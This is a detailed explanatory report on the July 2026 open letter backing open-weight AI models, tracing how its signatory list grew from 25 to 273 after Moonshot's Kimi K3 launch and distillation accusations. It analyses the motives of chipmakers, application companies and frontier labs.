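# The 2026 open letter for open-weight AI: how it grew from 25 to more than 270 signatories, and why frontier model builders signed

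## What the letter said and what prompted it

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in which 25 companies and organizations asked US policymakers not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French AI developer Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. The list later grew past 270 names.

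Eight days before the letter, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, had unveiled a model nearly as good as the best American ones and promised to let anyone download it. Two days before the letter, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying an American model to build it. Officials were openly discussing penalties, and some of the measures would also have hit American companies that use Chinese models.

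### Weights, open weights and distillation

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers measure a model's size by counting them. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then determine how the model responds to anything a user types, so anyone with a copy of the file has a copy of the model.

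The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing its weights. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, or to a partner's, and pay by the token, a unit about the length of a short word. The developer can watch for misuse, raise the price or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, run it on their own hardware and train it further, and the developer can't switch off those copies.

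"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", although people often use the two interchangeably. According to Combs in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, an open-source developer reveals the software and the development process so that others can reproduce the model, while an open-weight developer can keep both private. Licenses may further restrict how a model can be used. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the license for Moonshot's new model applies an extra condition to companies that sell access to hosted models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

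Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate its answers. The student is usually smaller, so it runs faster and costs less, and it picks up much of the teacher's behavior without repeating the teacher's training. Companies routinely distill their own models. But the method needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so a competitor can also try it on a closed model by opening an account and sending prompts. Distillation is not specific to open-weight models, since a company can distill a rival's model and keep the result closed.

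### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model of that class. Its designers split most of the model into 896 "experts", and a routing step picks 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Customers could pay to use K3 immediately. The weights followed on 27 July, three days after the letter, as a 1.56-terabyte download. They fit on an ordinary external drive, but Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more AI chips to run the model.

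Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's own table, K3 beat both on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, scoring 42.0 against 39.0 for Sol and 35.0 for Fable. Moonshot noted, however, that Fable had dropped to a fallback on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score. On HLE-Full, an exam of hard expert questions, K3 came about ten points behind Fable. Outside rankings were similar. Arena, one of the letter's 25 launch signatories, is a company that has people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. It found that developers preferred K3 to every leading US model for building web pages, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day. K3 ranked fourth in the world on the broader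 Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

So K3 was near the frontier but not at it. The timing surprised people. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, writes that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to get this close for another six months. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, charged just $0.87 for its V4 model, but K3 was stronger and its weights were due to be released.

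On Friday 17 July, the Nasdaq fell 1.4% and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026). Shares in the chipmaker TSMC dropped 7% even though it had just reported a 77% jump in quarterly operating profit, and SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, lost 9%. Chip stocks had already been sliding, as Gordon notes, so it is hard to say how much of this K3 caused. The clearest case is the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the leading open model since June. It lost 40% of its value in two days, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia, by comparison, was down 1.2% that Friday afternoon.

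### The restrictions officials had considered

People in Washington had been discussing a move against Chinese open models before K3 existed in public. On 15 July, the day before the launch, Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, described weeks of murmurs about a coming White House action. Then, on 20 July, came Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported that officials had considered four measures in 2025:

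- The Commerce Department looked at putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, the list of foreign organizations with which trade in US technology needs a license.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered a public advisory about threats from Chinese AI labs. An advisory binds nobody, but it would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' models.
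- The White House considered an executive order on hosting, meaning running a model on one's own servers. US companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains to target Chinese open models.

Axios calls these attempts at de facto bans, though none was a ban by name. That seems fair for the hosting order at least, since few companies would accept unlimited liability for a foreign model whose training they cannot examine. The Entity List is a less obvious way to ban a model, because it controls what Americans may export to a listed firm, not what they download from it. Axios's source nevertheless expected a listing to cut off US access in practice.

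According to Axios, officials killed all four measures to keep regulation from stifling innovation. But a Reuters report, summarized in Creative Collaboration's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), gives a different reason for the Entity List decision. A committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The two accounts could both be true of different stages. However, CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025. A freeze that broad is hard to attribute to worries about AI innovation, so diplomacy looks like the better explanation for this measure.

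The difference mattered in July, because the obstacle that Axios described was wearing away. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had been one of the main voices against restrictions, had left, and officials who put national security first had grown louder. One source expected them to work through procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models, which would be slower than a ban and harder to undo. Another said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. (Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as PPC Land reported.)

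David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI from outside, had made the same charge on 19 July, writing on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He said the labs had made their position clear and the rest of Silicon Valley should now do the same. Five days later, 25 companies and organizations set out their position in the open letter.

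### The accusation against Moonshot

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the subject of theft on television on 21 July. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for the purpose, which switched between ways of reaching the American models to avoid detection. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes the post. Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that distilled American models covertly and at industrial scale.

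In the same week, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and he objected only to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at proprietary technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this as an attempt to clear the way for action against Chinese companies without targeting open-weight models in general.

The history makes the accusation plausible. In February Anthropic had named Moonshot in a similar complaint, along with two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax. According to Anthropic's statement, as reported by TechInformed, the three had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But that complaint came months before K3 and does not directly concern Fable. Kratsios made the newer claim without showing evidence, and AI researchers criticized it for that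 within a day. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) collects their objections, including that copyright does not cover a model's output, so "theft" may be the wrong word even if the copying happened. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge, but added that companies in both countries distill widely, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

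The best-known reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 launched, by his count, on 15 July. His argument has two weaknesses. First, some people outside the United States must have been using Fable before July, because US officials briefly disrupted access for some foreign users in June, as Gordon mentions. Second, a developer can apply distillation late, to improve a model that is already mostly trained. The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable's outputs were the main source of K3's abilities, but they could still have helped.

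OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said on 22 July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems. On 23 July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint evaluation in which they judged K3's hacking abilities to be well below those of other frontier models. That weakened the case for treating K3 itself as a security emergency. The administration still pursued a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms like Moonshot had been getting access to advanced American chips. An official told Schwartz that talks on putting Moonshot on the Entity List were still preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

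### The argument of the letter

The letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. The signatories write that open-source code now supports most of the internet, as well as systems that the US military and federal agencies depend on. They see the same choice between openness and tight control ahead in AI. They propose judging American leadership by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector, rather than by whether it has the single best model.

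The comparison is a little generous to open weights. A programmer can read open-source code line by line to see what it does, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. By Combs's definition, an open-weight developer may also withhold the code and process that produced those numbers. Open weights therefore keep the 1980s freedom to run, modify and build on someone else's work, but only part of the transparency.

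The letter next argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on an advanced model without training their own and without "paying frontier-model prices for every task". The signatories think AI will be affordable for billions of everyday tasks only if organizations save the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialized ones for the rest. American companies were already doing this, often with Chinese models. DoorDash's chief technology officer told Gordon that the delivery company was moving lower-level work to Kimi because the results were better and cheaper.

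The signatories next argue that if many organizations can adapt and deploy advanced models, competition will spread beyond the model developers to the companies that sell chips, cloud computing, applications and services, and prices will fall. They present this as the way to keep the gains from AI out of "a few hands".

The passage on customer control is about dependence on a single provider. A company that builds its business on one provider's closed model may be locked in, or may lose what it has built when the provider changes something. With open weights, it can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes. The signatories give no concrete example, but they had a recent one. When US officials disrupted access to Fable in June, affected users abroad had no copy to fall back on. Days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 with a pointed remark that a handful of rules should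 not be able to take frontier intelligence away.

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a released model is beyond its developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition. Their first reason is that cyberattackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

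Their second reason is that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that closed models can also fail or be broken into in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models, they say, let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. Anthropic disputed both parts of this argument within days, and the evidence on whether openness favors defenders is mixed enough to need separate treatment. But the letter itself is in tension on one point, because the signatories want protections that answer "real and demonstrated harms" while admitting that, for an open model, it may be too late once harm appears. The rule is workable for a closed model, which the developer can still change or withdraw. They also discuss misuse only as hacking and do not mention biological weapons, where it is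 less clear that giving defenders the same model would help.

The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They add, more vaguely, that policy should consider how applications can spread "sovereign" use of AI through the economy. They do not name any sums, bills or agencies. They also do not say when a restriction would no longer be premature, which is the central question in their dispute with the more cautious labs.

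The last substantive passage concerns distillation. The signatories write that policymakers should not confuse this widely used technique with misappropriation, and they place it in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but they favor targeted legal and commercial measures over sweeping restrictions on the technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. It looks less radical beside Kratsios's posts of the same week, which also defend ordinary distillation and object to an illegitimate kind. He and the signatories differ over the remedy, because an Entity List designation applies to a whole company, whereas the signatories would rather target the specific unlawful act.

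### What the signatories left out

The words "China", "Moonshot" and "Kimi" do not appear in the letter, even though Chinese models were the reason Washington was discussing restrictions. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted the omission on the day. The signatories ask for no premature restrictions on "open models", without qualification. Taken literally, this covers an American company's right to run K3, but given the letter's title, it could mean only that the government should leave American open models alone. A company that wanted Moonshot on the Entity List could therefore sign alongside one that ran its products on Kimi.

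Naming China would also have been awkward. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai that China would encourage open source, and had criticized countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, observes that Xi was by then making much the same case for openness as the American coalition.

The letter also contains no promises, so signatories do not have to release a model, publish weights by some date or keep future models open. A company that sells only closed models could sign it without changing anything it does. A signature is therefore evidence of what a company wanted from the government, but not of what it planned to do with its own weights.

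### Who organized it

The letter was a joint statement that listed Nvidia alphabetically among 25 signatories, but press coverage mostly attributed it to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, because he shared it in his first post on X. GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* reprinted the entire letter as "the full post from Huang", and Lichtenberg calls it "Huang's letter". The post had more than 63 million views by the time PPC Land wrote about it. Huang's message was milder than some of the headlines. "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," he wrote, and he argued that open models improve security, speed up innovation and give countries and companies control over their technology.

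Most likely, Microsoft organized the letter and Huang made it widely known. Willison writes that Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, though he does not say how he knows. Nvidia published a fixed copy with the launch signatories, while Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the growing list, which suggests that Microsoft was collecting names. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared the letter the same day and wrote that "we are outlining a path" together with others in the industry. An organizer might write that, but so might any signatory. Shepard, reporting for Bloomberg, describes a coalition that Nvidia and Microsoft led together, though. Who drafted the text is not public.

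## How the list of signatories grew from 25 to more than 270

Microsoft added names to the letter over ten days, taking it from 25 signatories at its launch on Friday 24 July 2026 to more than 270 by Monday 3 August. The new signatories included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, whose absence commentators had noticed on the first day. Press reports from this period give at least five different totals, several of them for the same date. The totals appear to be correct, but some reports give the wrong dates for them.

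### The count from day to day

Nvidia's copy of the letter stayed at 25 names. Microsoft kept adding names to the copy on its web page but left the date at the top as 24 July, a Friday. A reporter who opened the page the following Tuesday saw every name added by then, with nothing to show when each signatory had joined.

The earliest dated count comes from a Chinese article, Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026; roughly, "The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI"). It went online shortly after noon on 24 July, Washington time, and counted 25 names on Microsoft's page. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, counts 32, including OpenAI, Cisco and GitHub. It says all 32 had spoken out on Friday, but it is time-stamped 17:03 on Saturday. If that is Beijing time, it was 5 a.m. in Washington, and seven organizations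 had joined in under 17 hours. Arkolith's *Open-Weight AI Letter Turns Policy Into a Cost Fight* puts the total at 35 by 25 July.

PPC Land's later report that 77 organizations had signed on 24 July can't be right, because its list includes Google. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* named Google among the absentees at launch, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google joined over the weekend. PPC Land's article also covers Anthropic's post of 27 July, so its writer probably copied the list around then and took the date from the top of the letter. Forlini's (2026) *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* avoided the mistake by describing Microsoft's version as the same letter with an expanded list.

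| Date of the count | Signatories | Source | Large AI developers not seen in earlier counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral |
| 24–25 July | 32 | Xinhua | OpenAI |
| 25 July | 35 | Arkolith | none named |
| about 27–28 July (reported as 24 July) | 77 | PPC Land | Google, SpaceX |
| 2 August | 235 | Willison | Amazon |
| 3 August | more than 270 | Microsoft's page | none |

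The last two rows suggest that almost 40 organizations joined in a single day. That is possible, but Willison wrote his summary for a newsletter to his sponsors before posting it on his blog, so his count of 235 may be older than the date on the post. The list clearly grew fastest after the first weekend, when Huang's post and the coverage of it were hard to miss. It tripled between PPC Land's count and Willison's.

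### When OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined

Microsoft lists the signatories alphabetically, so the only way to tell when each company joined is to compare the snapshots, which give a range of times rather than an exact hour.

OpenAI was the first of the four to sign. On Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, and that he was glad to see Huang's post. OpenAI had not signed when 杨 reported those remarks in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, but it was on the list by the time Xinhua's story appeared. The company made little fuss about signing, as TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, conveys. Axios reports that OpenAI joined during the weekend, which fits with a signature late on Friday night or early on Saturday.

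On Saturday morning in China, 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed because both were preparing to list their shares at valuations near $1 trillion, which depended on selling closed models at high prices. Less than six hours later, Xinhua reported that OpenAI was among the signatories. The argument may still be right about Anthropic, but OpenAI signed despite preparing for the same kind of listing, so a planned share sale alone does not determine whether a company signs.

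According to Axios, Google joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. SpaceX's signing date is less clear. Elon Musk wrote on X at launch that he fully supported the letter, as 杨 reported, but none of his companies was among the original 25 signatories. SpaceX first appears in PPC Land's list of 77.

SpaceX's signature covers the developer of the Grok models, because Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX. Axios calls the business SpaceXAI. The name "xAI", under which Musk founded the company, does not appear on the final list.

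Amazon seems to have signed last. PPC Land named 29 of the 77 signatories, including smaller companies such as DoorDash and the web-hosting company Vercel, so it is unlikely to have left out Amazon if Amazon had been on the list. Willison names Amazon on 2 August, so it most likely signed in the week between the two reports.

On launch day, Huxiu listed five big companies that had not signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Apple. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed within ten days, but Apple and Anthropic never did.

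Huxiu's writer also doubted that anyone able to bring Nvidia and Meta together had failed to reach Google and OpenAI, and concluded that their absence was probably deliberate. If OpenAI was asked and refused, it changed its mind within about a day. A slower internal review would explain the delay equally well, because a company about to go public has good reason to have its lawyers read a policy letter before signing it. No public account establishes which explanation is correct.

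The late signatories did not get the text changed. Apart from the names, Microsoft's final PDF differs from Nvidia's launch PDF only in dropping a hyphen from "open-weight models" in the second paragraph. It keeps everything that might have bothered a seller of closed models, including the complaint about frontier-model prices and the warning about critical technology in the hands of a few providers. OpenAI and Google therefore signed a finished statement that described their own business as part of the problem. They may have thought the wording was harmless, or that not signing would look worse.

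Their arrival also made an observation from the first day out of date. Tom's Hardware had pointed out that none of the launch signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This was true only of the signatories' own models, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's to its cloud customers. After the weekend, it was no longer true of the list even in that narrower sense.

### Why the list stopped at 273

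In its statement of 3 August, Microsoft put the number of signatories at "more than 270". The web page and the PDF both list 273 names. These include all 25 launch signatories, so 248 organizations joined later.

The list stopped growing because Microsoft closed it, and there is no sign that interest had run out. "We are no longer adding new signatories," the company states on its contact page for the letter, where it offers to keep interested organizations in mind for "future initiatives". It does not say when it closed the list, but it probably did so on 3 August or very soon afterward. Microsoft's page still had the same 273 names and the same 3 August date in late November, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) still gave the August figure on 29 October.

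So at least 273 organizations were willing to sign. That count is a poor measure of how the industry as a whole divides, though, because nobody published a list of the organizations that declined when Microsoft or Nvidia approached them.

### Who is on the final list

The table below counts each organization once and sorts them by what they mainly sell or do. The exception is the first row, which holds the eight companies with the money and computing power to train large general-purpose models at or near the frontier, even if they earn most of their revenue from something else, as Nvidia does. After the first row, the figures for the final list are approximate because many signatories are young startups that could fit under two headings.

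| Kind of organization | At launch | Final list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model developers | 4 | 8 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Smaller model developers | 3 | about 25 | Arcee AI, Cohere, Reflection, Sakana AI |
| Chips, servers and other hardware | 1 | about 12 | AMD, Cisco, Dell, Intel |
| Cloud and hosting | 1 | about 40 | Cloudflare, CoreWeave, Hugging Face, Together AI |
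| Security | 1 | about 15 | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler |
| Investors | 3 | about 10 | Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Y Combinator |
| Nonprofits and associations | 3 | about 13 | EleutherAI, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Business software, applications and the rest | 9 | about 150 | Box, DoorDash, Replit, Uber, Workday |

Model developers made up 7 of the 25 launch signatories (28%) but only about 12% of the final list. The coalition grew mostly by adding companies that use models or run them for others. Four of the 248 additions were large developers, which doubled the number of large developers on the list.

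Mistral is the most debatable entry in the first row because it has far less money than the other seven. Several companies outside that row have also trained language models from scratch, including Cohere, AI21, Arcee AI, Poolside, Reka and IBM (which the table counts under business software). Black Forest Labs and Runway make image and video models. Other signatories, such as Nous Research, are better known for retraining models that someone else released, which would be hard without open weights.

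The organizers seem to have begun with companies they already worked with. Four launch signatories, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection, were also among the eight founding members of a group that Nvidia set up to build open models together, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. A fifth member, LangChain, signed the letter later, and the other three (Cursor, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab) are not on the final list.

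#### Signatories from outside the United States

Two of the 25 launch signatories, Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, were European, although some of the first reports described all 25 as American technology companies. The final list is more international. It includes SAP and Siemens from Germany, Nokia from Finland, Spotify from Sweden, Cohere from Canada, AI21 from Israel and Atlassian from Australia. The Japanese signatories include Sakana AI and the security company Trend Micro, which signed as TrendAI.

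Lenovo is the oddest signatory of a letter about American AI leadership, since one of its two main offices is in Beijing. The other is in North Carolina. Lenovo makes computers and servers, so it gains from open models in the same way Dell does. US policy toward Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, prompted the letter, but none of them signed, and their support would not have helped its case in Washington.

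#### Names that are not independent of each other

Some of the 273 signatories share an owner or leader, so the list represents fewer than 273 separate decisions. It includes both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Matt Mullenweg runs two other signatories, Automattic and WordPress.org.

Even the first 25 signatories overlapped. Huxiu noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both signed, had led the founding of another signatory, the American Innovators Network, in April 2025. The network lobbies for what the two firms call "Little Tech".

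Y Combinator's influence also extends to the companies it has backed. It gives startups money and training in return for a share of the company, and Coinbase, DoorDash, Dropbox, GitLab, Replit and Scale all went through its program. Each could decide for itself whether to sign, and most are now large companies with their own interests. But the list spread partly through existing ties between investors and the companies they had backed. Counting the subsidiaries and the lobby group as part of their parents lowers the total by only a few, but adjusting it for investment ties is much harder.

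The list also gives every name equal weight. Google counts for one, and so does a startup with a handful of employees. Huxiu's writer searched for information on Mariana Minerals, a launch signatory, found nothing useful and declined to make anything up. (It is a mining startup.)

### Why companies that build on other firms' models signed

The largest group of signatories is companies that sell products built with AI but mostly rely on models that others trained. Such a company can pay the developer of a closed model, pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, or run an open-weight model itself.

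A company that uses a closed model can buy it from only one seller, or at most from that seller and a few partners. Any number of hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can move to another without changing models. At July 2026 list prices, a company that generates 10 billion output tokens a month would pay $500,000 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $150,000 for Kimi K3 from Moonshot itself, not counting input tokens.

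Michele Catasta, the president and head of AI at Replit, told Forlini the day after the letter came out that a ban would "create an awful precedent". Replit lets people create software by describing what they want, and it does not currently make its own models. Catasta also thought Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he expected everyone in the field to welcome because companies were spending so much on AI. Replit had already tested K3, and he called it "pretty exceptional" at design, which matters to Replit because it wants customers who are not programmers.

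His point about prices applies even to a company that would never use a Chinese model. If customers can leave for K3, Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to charge less, and all their customers benefit. It is unclear how strong this effect is. Anthropic had kept Fable's price high even though DeepSeek's V4 cost a small fraction as much. A cheap model puts pressure on an expensive one only if it does the customer's job nearly as well. K3 came much closer to doing so than earlier open models had, so application companies had more to lose from a ban in July 2026 than a year before.

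Catasta did not say what the precedent would be, but probably meant that Washington would have established a power to decide which models an American company may build on, and could later use it against models from elsewhere. The Trump administration had just done something similar in June, when, as Forlini recounts, it effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. Weights that a company has already downloaded keep working if a model is withdrawn this way, although a ban on using them could make them illegal to run.

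DoorDash, which is among PPC Land's 77 names, is an example from outside the software industry. It was already moving simpler work to Kimi. Catasta and DoorDash were both willing to praise a Chinese model in public, which the letter avoids doing. Other application companies may have wanted only cheap American open models, but their signatures don't show whether they did.

Some companies on the list sell access to many models at once. PPC Land gives the example of a marketing analytics program that runs on a service from Snowflake, a data company that signed the letter. The service lets customers choose among Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and a Mistral model. Snowflake can offer customers more if no developer controls the whole supply, and it needn't care whether any one model is open or closed.

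Hosting companies depend on open weights most directly. The developer of a closed model decides which clouds may run it, and usually picks very large ones. A smaller host such as Together AI or Fireworks AI makes its money by running models that anyone may download. Very large models like K3 help such hosts, since few application companies have enough chips to run one themselves. But the extra condition in K3's license gives Moonshot some say over the biggest sellers of its model, so the competition among hosts that the letter promises is less open for K3 than for a model with no such condition.

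The investors' reasons follow from those of the companies they fund. 吕 points out that most startups can't afford to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. If Washington restricted open weights, startups would need more capital to build the same product, and venture funds would have fewer chances to sell their shares at a profit. Huxiu says American startups that rely on cheap open models would have to buy from expensive closed suppliers, and many would struggle to survive. Neither gives figures. Startups could also switch to American or European open models, which a measure aimed at China would not affect, so the damage would depend on how much worse those models were for the job.

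Forlini did not believe the industry's loftier explanations that week. She thought some of the concern was real, but that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. That is plainly true of the application companies, and Catasta hardly hid it. They can still be right about prices, since a company that pays for AI every day knows what a cheaper supplier is worth to it. But their business interest limits what a policymaker can learn from their signatures. About 150 companies that buy or adapt models can show that restrictions would cost them money, but they have no special knowledge of whether an attacker could do serious harm with the same weights.

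## Why Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Mistral signed

A company that trains large models knows more than its customers about what a set of weights can do, so its opinion on releasing them should count for more. Eight of the signatories have the money and computing power to train models at or near the frontier. OpenAI's, Google's and SpaceX's reasons for signing are harder to explain than those of the other five, which had less to lose because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money from something other than their own models, and Mistral built its business on open ones.

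That week, Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps predict where it stands on open weights. That rule of thumb works very well for Nvidia but less well for Meta, which went from open models to closed ones and back again while advertising funded the company throughout. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and kept it shallow.

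### Nvidia

Three days before the letter, Huang called the Chinese open models excellent and said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them, in an interview published as Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). "Free AI should be great for hardware," he said, since more people and businesses would use it. Investors had been selling chip stocks since K3 came out, partly because they feared that cheap, efficient models would make the industry's data centers look unnecessary. Huang didn't think OpenAI and Anthropic should be afraid either. He argued that free models introduce people to AI, and that many of them will later pay for a closed service that is more convenient, more reliable or better.

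In the same interview, Huang urged Anthropic to offer everyone Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company had restricted to selected users. He asked for it "as a service", which would keep its weights closed, though a campaigner for openness would have wanted them released. He seems to want people to use more AI of every kind, which is also what a chipmaker would want.

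#### Why a free model can help a company that sells chips

Chips and AI models are complements, so when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other.

Suppose a company pays $1.00 each time a closed model does some task. The seller keeps $0.60 as margin and spends the other $0.40 on computing (chips, buildings and electricity). Then another developer releases a model with free weights that does the task equally well. Customers now pay only for computing, so the price drops to $0.40.

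How much more they use the model depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, use is multiplied by (new price ÷ old price) raised to the power of the elasticity. If the new price is 0.40 times the old one and the elasticity is −1.5, use is multiplied by 0.40^(−1.5), or about 3.95.

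| Invented example | Price per task | Tasks | Model seller's margin | Computing revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $1.00 | 1 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Free model, elasticity −1.5 | $0.40 | 3.95 | $0 | $1.58 |
| Free model, elasticity −0.5 | $0.40 | 1.58 | $0 | $0.63 |

With the higher elasticity, computing revenue almost quadruples. With the lower one, customers spend less in total than before ($0.63 instead of $1.00), but the sellers of computing still earn more, because each task needs as much computing as before and customers run more tasks. On these assumptions, any increase in use raises their revenue. The closed model's seller loses its whole margin in both cases.

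The assumptions are generous, though. The free model has to be just as good and need the same amount of computing, and the price of computing has to stay the same, although a sudden fourfold rise in demand for scarce chips would raise it. Nobody knows whether demand for AI has the same elasticity across a 60% price cut. The investors who sold in July were particularly worried about efficiency. If the free model needed only half as much computing, the price would fall to $0.20, and computing revenue at the lower elasticity would be about $0.45 instead of $0.63.

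A bigger problem for Nvidia is that the example treats the model seller's margin as money that never reaches a chipmaker, when closed labs spend heavily on chips to train their next models. If the model seller had been spending its entire $0.60 on chips, the sellers of computing would have been getting the full $1.00 before the free model arrived. At an elasticity of −1.5 they would still gain, but at −0.5 their revenue would fall to $0.63. (At −0.5, they would break even if the lab had been spending about 39% of its margin on chips.) So Huang is right if people use a lot more AI when it gets cheaper, or if the closed labs stop buying their chips from Nvidia.

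#### Nvidia's ties to the closed labs

The closed labs may well buy fewer Nvidia chips. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, in part by building their own chips, and that users of open models could eventually replace them as Nvidia's main market. Google and Amazon already have their own AI chips, TPU and Trainium. Tom's Hardware points out that the companies and regional clouds that run open models have no chip programs of their own. Huang said in January that one in four tokens already came from an open model.

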